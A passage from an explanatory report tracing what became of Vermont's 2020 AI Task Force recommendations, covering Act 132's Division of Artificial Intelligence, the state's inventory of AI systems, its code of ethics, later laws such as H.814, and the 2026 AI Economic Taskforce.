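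The incentives were subsidised computing, co-working space, grants and competitions, which suited an industry of small firms. A company that trains its own models has to buy or rent powerful processors, often before it has anything to sell, and a subsidy would lower that cost. Shared offices could help people in a thinly populated state meet others doing similar work. Grants would give small businesses money in advance, and competitions could reward whoever solved a particular problem. The Task Force saw promise in public safety, public health and precision agriculture, in which farmers use detailed data to manage individual animals or parts of a field.

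These tools are specific, but legislators could not budget for them without deciding how much to spend and who would qualify. They would also have had to decide what to ask for in return for subsidies. Vermont could have required companies that took public money or computing time to follow the draft Code, which would have given the Code some force without a general regulation.

The education proposals were broader, including outreach to promote AI education in schools, a role for Vermont's colleges and universities in education and workforce programmes, and more public education about the opportunities and risks of AI. Duncan disagreed with the Task Force on regulation but had a similar concern about education. He told VTDigger that ignorance was the greatest threat to the future of AI, and he worried especially about public officials who did not understand its power. Public education would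 also have made the draft Code more useful, because people who know what to ask are more likely to challenge a decision. But school outreach and training for officials need different teachers, and a general call for education doesn't settle which should come first.

The report devoted a single paragraph to retraining, which was very little even for a task force that thought the forecasts of job losses were inflated. A working programme would have to identify the people at risk, choose skills that employers will still want when the course ends, and support students who can't afford to stop earning.

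## What became of the recommendations?

Legislators took up the business incentives first, without success. In February 2020, a month after the final report came out, Cina asked for appropriations, and on 11 February two Democrats introduced H.920, a bill about the Task Force's economic incentive recommendations. According to LegiScan's *VT H0920* (2020), Chesnut-Tangerman had the House move the bill two days later from the Committee on Energy and Technology to the Committee on Commerce and Economic Development, where it died.

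The second committee suited a bill about grants and office space, but the first committee had shaped the Task Force and probably knew its work better. Covid-19 reached Vermont in March and may have ended any chance H.920 had of passing. There is no sign that the legislature later funded the subsidised computing, co-working space, grants or competitions.

### From a commission to a division

Two bills followed in early 2021. H.263, introduced on 16 February, would have required the secretary of Digital Services to list every automated decision system the state developed, used or bought, and to set standards for them. According to BillTrack50's *VT H0263* (2021), the bill would also have made discrimination by such a system an unfair practice. On 9 March, Cina and three other House members introduced H.410, which included the Task Force's definition of AI and its plan for a commission.

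H.263 never got out of committee. H.410 included its inventory but not its clause on discrimination, the part that might have helped someone whom a system had treated unfairly.

H.410 spent a year in the House. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.410 (Act 132)* (2022) lists Cina, Combs, Dooley and an executive from Faraday among the witnesses at the Committee on Energy and Technology. The House passed the bill on 24 March 2022, according to FastDemocracy's *H 410* (2022). The House had probably narrowed the bill by then, because the title that reached the Senate referred only to AI "in State government".

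The Vermont Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Draft No. 2.1* (2022), dated 20 April, then replaced everything after the bill's opening formula. Its first finding was about the Task Force and the 2018 and 2019 laws behind it, which is good evidence that legislators saw the bill as a continuation of that work. The Senate passed H.410 on 4 May, and the House accepted the changes two days later. Governor Scott signed it on 24 May as Act 132, and it took effect on 1 July 2022.

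Vermont Office of Legislative Counsel's *Act No. 132 (H.410)* (2022) describes a Division of Artificial Intelligence, a director to run it, and an advisory council. The Task Force had recommended a single commission.

| | Proposed commission | Act 132 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | An independent body | A Division inside the Agency of Digital Services, whose secretary appoints the director |
| Scope | AI in Vermont generally | AI that state government develops, uses or buys |
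| Members | Legislators among them | An AI Council of ten, with six seats for state officials and none for legislators |
| Staff | A small staff | One position |
| Powers | Advise, propose laws and report every year | Review the state's systems, propose a code of ethics, advise the legislature and report every year |
| Duration | Permanent | No end date for the Division; the AI Council was to expire in June 2027 |

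The loss of independence matters most. In the state's first inventory, the Agency of Digital Services used eight of the eleven systems, so the Division was largely reviewing its own parent agency's software. The arrangement had a practical advantage, since officials who handle purchases can question a supplier before the state signs a contract. The agency has since introduced an AI disclosure form for that purpose.

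Neither design included the power to switch a system off. In January 2026 a Vermont House bill, *An act relating to the Agency of Digital Services*, proposed letting the agency "request" an end to the use of a hazardous system, which suggests that it had no explicit authority even to make such a request.

Act 132 also put a definition of AI into law. The wording in Vermont Statutes Online's *Division of Artificial Intelligence* largely follows the European definition but also mentions imitating intelligent behaviour, as the dictionary definition in the Task Force's draft did. The statute refers to a "specific" goal instead of a "complex" one, but "specific" is no better at distinguishing AI from ordinary software.

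The first AI Council included four former members of the Task Force: Combs (as co-chair), Dooley, Lyall and Cohn (Raiche, 2023). By September 2025, Cohn was the only one of the four still on the Council.

### A code with instructions

The state's code of ethics, which the AI Council produced in 2023, is narrower than the 2020 draft. The draft started from citizens' rights and addressed anyone who made or used AI in Vermont, while the state code applies to government and deals with when an agency should use AI at all. Davis and Raiche (2025) told legislators in *AI Council Update* that the state code separated appropriate from inappropriate uses and described the characteristics of good systems. Some of the European language survives in the state code. Dignity, the first of the draft's five rights, is also in the Council's guiding statement, which calls for a human-centred use of AI that respects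 every person's value.

The Council then supplied much of the practical detail that the Task Force had left out when it condensed the EU guidelines. By 2024 it had written a procedure for assessing a system's impact, a set of measures for reducing risks and a plan for monitoring. It also designed a standard notice, which it compared to a nutrition label, for AI that makes decisions. In the earlier example of benefits fraud, an applicant who saw such a notice would know that software had played a part, but the notice alone would not give them a right to a human review.

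Separate rules specify what state employees may use generative AI for and include a more detailed procedure for using it in several languages during an emergency.

### Eleven systems, then twenty-six

The inventory gave legislators the list of government systems that the Task Force had not had time to compile. The first version, *Report regarding Inventory of Artificial Intelligence Usage* (Nailor, 2022), listed eleven systems, including the traffic-sign tool from the University of Vermont. Others rated road surfaces, detected intrusions on state computers, adjusted the state's network or converted scanned documents into searchable text. None scored applicants for benefits or recognised faces.

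None of the eleven systems had undergone a bias test by an independent third party. Nailor, then the interim secretary of Digital Services, argued that such tests were not relevant to every system and that a program could pass one and still behave unfairly, depending on how an agency used it. He preferred to monitor results continuously, as the federal standards institute NIST recommended. That is sensible for a tool that finds road signs, but an agency's monitoring of its own software is no substitute for an outside test when the system judges people.

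Another column in the inventory was useless. Act 132 asked whether each system made independent decisions, and the answer was "yes" eleven times, because almost any AI makes some kind of decision. Nailor suggested asking instead whether a system could act on its own. He also wanted to drop automated decision systems that were not AI, such as spreadsheets and minor apps, unless someone judged them risky. That would keep the list manageable, but a simple formula can deny a person a service just as machine learning can, so a lot would depend on who judged the risk.

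The inventory did little to answer the question about cost posed earlier in Act 137. Only two of the eleven entries included a dollar figure: $780,000 for a security product and $250,000 a year for document software that was not yet in use.

The list grew to 16 tools in the January 2024 version, according to VTTA's *What Does Vermont’s Public AI Inventory Reveal?*. *2026 Annual Report* (Reilly-Hughes, 2026) lists 26. The true number is probably higher, since a few entries cover a whole group, such as "Security Tools". The newer tools include software for tax administration and roadside truck inspections, which is more likely to affect how the state treats a particular person than a program that grades pavement.

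The best-known entry is ChatVT, a general-purpose assistant that the Division built for state employees and launched in 2024. It cost about $1 per user, and more than 700 employees were actively using it by December 2025. Reilly-Hughes, the current secretary of Digital Services, describes the Division's task as "overseeing and enabling" the adoption of AI. The Task Force had wanted the state to use and examine AI, but it had not planned for one small office to do both. The Division calls ChatVT its flagship service, so it has a stake in the findings of any review of it.

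### Beyond state government

Act 132 required the AI Council to advise by January 2025 on whether the Division should also deal with AI outside state government. The Vermont Council on Artificial Intelligence's *2025 Report on the Future of the AI Council* (2025) supported this, within limits. The Council wanted to become a hub for collecting good practices and sharing them with businesses and other institutions. It asked for six more members, including people with knowledge of small business, copyright and digital privacy. It also asked for a two-year term that would renew automatically unless the legislature ended it.

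The Council spent part of 2024 reading other states' bills and considering what a Vermont regulator might look like, but it did not ask for power over companies. That would have required money, permanent staff and rule-making authority, and the members had no firm view about where in government to put it. The Council was more concerned than the Task Force, however. It wrote that Vermonters were already feeling the effects of badly run AI systems in the private sector, and it called for "carefully crafted" policy at the state, regional and federal levels.

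In May 2025, Combs and Raiche told a House committee that the Council recommended extending oversight to private-sector applications (*Vermont AI Governance & 2025 Council Report Overview*, 2025). This was a broader request than the written report's recommendation of guidance and education. In September, Davis and Raiche again called the request a "modest expansion" and asked legislators whether they saw a future regulatory role for the Council.

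The legislature responded in part the following spring with H.814, which Scott signed on 18 May 2026. Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends the AI Council to 30 June 2030, three years longer than planned, but without automatic renewal. It adds seats for health care, public education, the state treasurer and an appointee of the governor, but reserves none for small business, copyright or digital privacy. The social workers' association, which had sent Cina to the Task Force, now fills the seat for ethics and human rights. Another law in June added two officials who regulate professions, bringing the council to 16 members.

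The Division's remit still covers only state government. Yet by 15 January 2027 the Council must advise the legislature on how regulated professions should use generative AI, and on health insurers' use of AI in deciding whether a treatment is justified. Much of this happens in private companies and clinics. Legislators have asked for advice on more subjects without giving the Division authority over them, and H.814 provides no extra staff.

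The same law recognises six neurological rights, including the privacy of mental and neural data and protection from unauthorised interference with brain activity. Like the draft Code, it sets no penalties. It leaves the Council to propose definitions of the main terms.

### New rules after all

About nine months after the Task Force advised against new AI-specific rules, Vermont adopted one for police use of facial recognition. The state's attorney general had already sued the facial recognition company Clearview AI in March 2020, using existing law, as the Task Force expected officials to do. In October 2020, Act 166 barred police from using facial recognition until the legislature authorised it, with a narrow exception borrowed from the rules on police drones. Legislators added another exception in 2021 for investigations into the sexual exploitation of children.

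The ban was part of a broader law on policing, and that year's national debate about the police is a more likely cause than the final report. The ban also shows that the Task Force could have recommended at least one specific rule. Its members knew about the illegal programme at the Department of Motor Vehicles, and they didn't need to predict how the technology would develop to recommend a ban that applies until legislators vote otherwise.

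Rules for private uses of AI took much longer. According to *Vermont AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026), an unofficial guide from Recording Law, by March 2026 Vermont had a law on election deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings) and had updated a criminal statute to cover deepfake pornography. Broader bills on high-risk AI and automated employment decisions were still proposals.

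The 2026 session also took up general privacy law, which Vermont had lacked when the Task Force borrowed from Europe. *Data Privacy, Technology and AI*, a summary of the session by the law firm DRM, describes a data privacy act, S.71, that takes effect on 1 January 2028. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until June 2029 companies get a chance to correct violations. People cannot sue under it, so it is weaker for an injured person than the liability rule Duncan had wanted. It also exempts insurers, financial institutions and employment data, so it will not cover some of the decisions where a biased system could do the most damage.

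A companion bill, H.211, covers data brokers, which are companies that collect and sell personal information. It raises their annual registration fee from $100 to $900 and requires them to post a $20,000 bond and disclose more about what they sell. The state's advertising campaign with Faraday had depended on such data. There is no evidence that the 2020 report prompted either measure or the laws on deepfakes.

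### Education, retraining and a second task force

The education and retraining proposals have led to scattered activity. Act 132 made public outreach and education part of the AI Council's job, and the Council lists a partnership with AIVermont, a group that helps educators adopt AI. By 2025 the state had trained more than 300 of its employees. No statewide programme for schools like the one the Task Force proposed appears to exist.

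The closest thing to retraining is an apprenticeship that the Agency of Digital Services began in 2025 with the company Catalyte. The agency chose nine Vermonters with an aptitude for technology, some of whom had managed a hotel or worked in shops, and designed five months of paid training followed by a two-year apprenticeship. Seven were in the programme six months later. But losing a job to AI was not a reason for selection, and nine places are very few. The agency's account also doesn't mention the 2020 report.

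On the day he signed H.814, Scott also created the Vermont Artificial Intelligence Economic Taskforce through Executive Order 04-26. (Vermont Business Magazine's *Governor Scott establishes Vermont AI Economic Taskforce* gives the order's number as 01-26.) Neale Lunderville, the chief executive of Vermont Gas, chairs the taskforce, and the secretaries of Digital Services and of Commerce are co-chairs. The other members applied to join. According to the University of Vermont, they come from ten counties and from fields such as higher education, health care, energy and non-profit work. Kirk Dombrowski, the university's vice president for research, is one of them.

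The governor gave the group 90 days, or until 16 August 2026, to identify up to five ways for state employees to serve the public better with AI. It also had to design training for agency leaders. Three working groups have longer assignments:

- Economic Acceleration, under Dombrowski, is to write an AI readiness framework for the state by the end of 2026.
- Small Business Competitiveness is to produce a set of tools to help small employers adopt AI.
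- Community Resilience is to write a guide for communities and map the effects of AI on Vermont's towns.

It is unclear whether the group met the August deadline or what it recommended.

The governor wants recommendations on investment and the workforce, so the assignment addresses much of what H.920 and the retraining proposal had left undone. In 2018 the legislature asked whether the state should use AI and whether it needed to regulate it, whereas the governor's order assumes adoption and focuses on where it would bring benefits. The announcement does not mention regulation or reserve seats for civil liberties or organised labour. It leaves the use of AI within state government to the AI Council, even though the first deliverable concerns that use.

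Lunderville has argued that Vermont should act quickly, warning in the governor's announcement that if the state waited, people elsewhere would make its choices for it. He told Weinstein (2026), in *A new body will recommend how state government and Vermont businesses could adopt AI*, that AI might cut a manufacturer's work on a request for proposals from 20 hours to five and could take over routine tasks in towns that rely on volunteers and part-time clerks.
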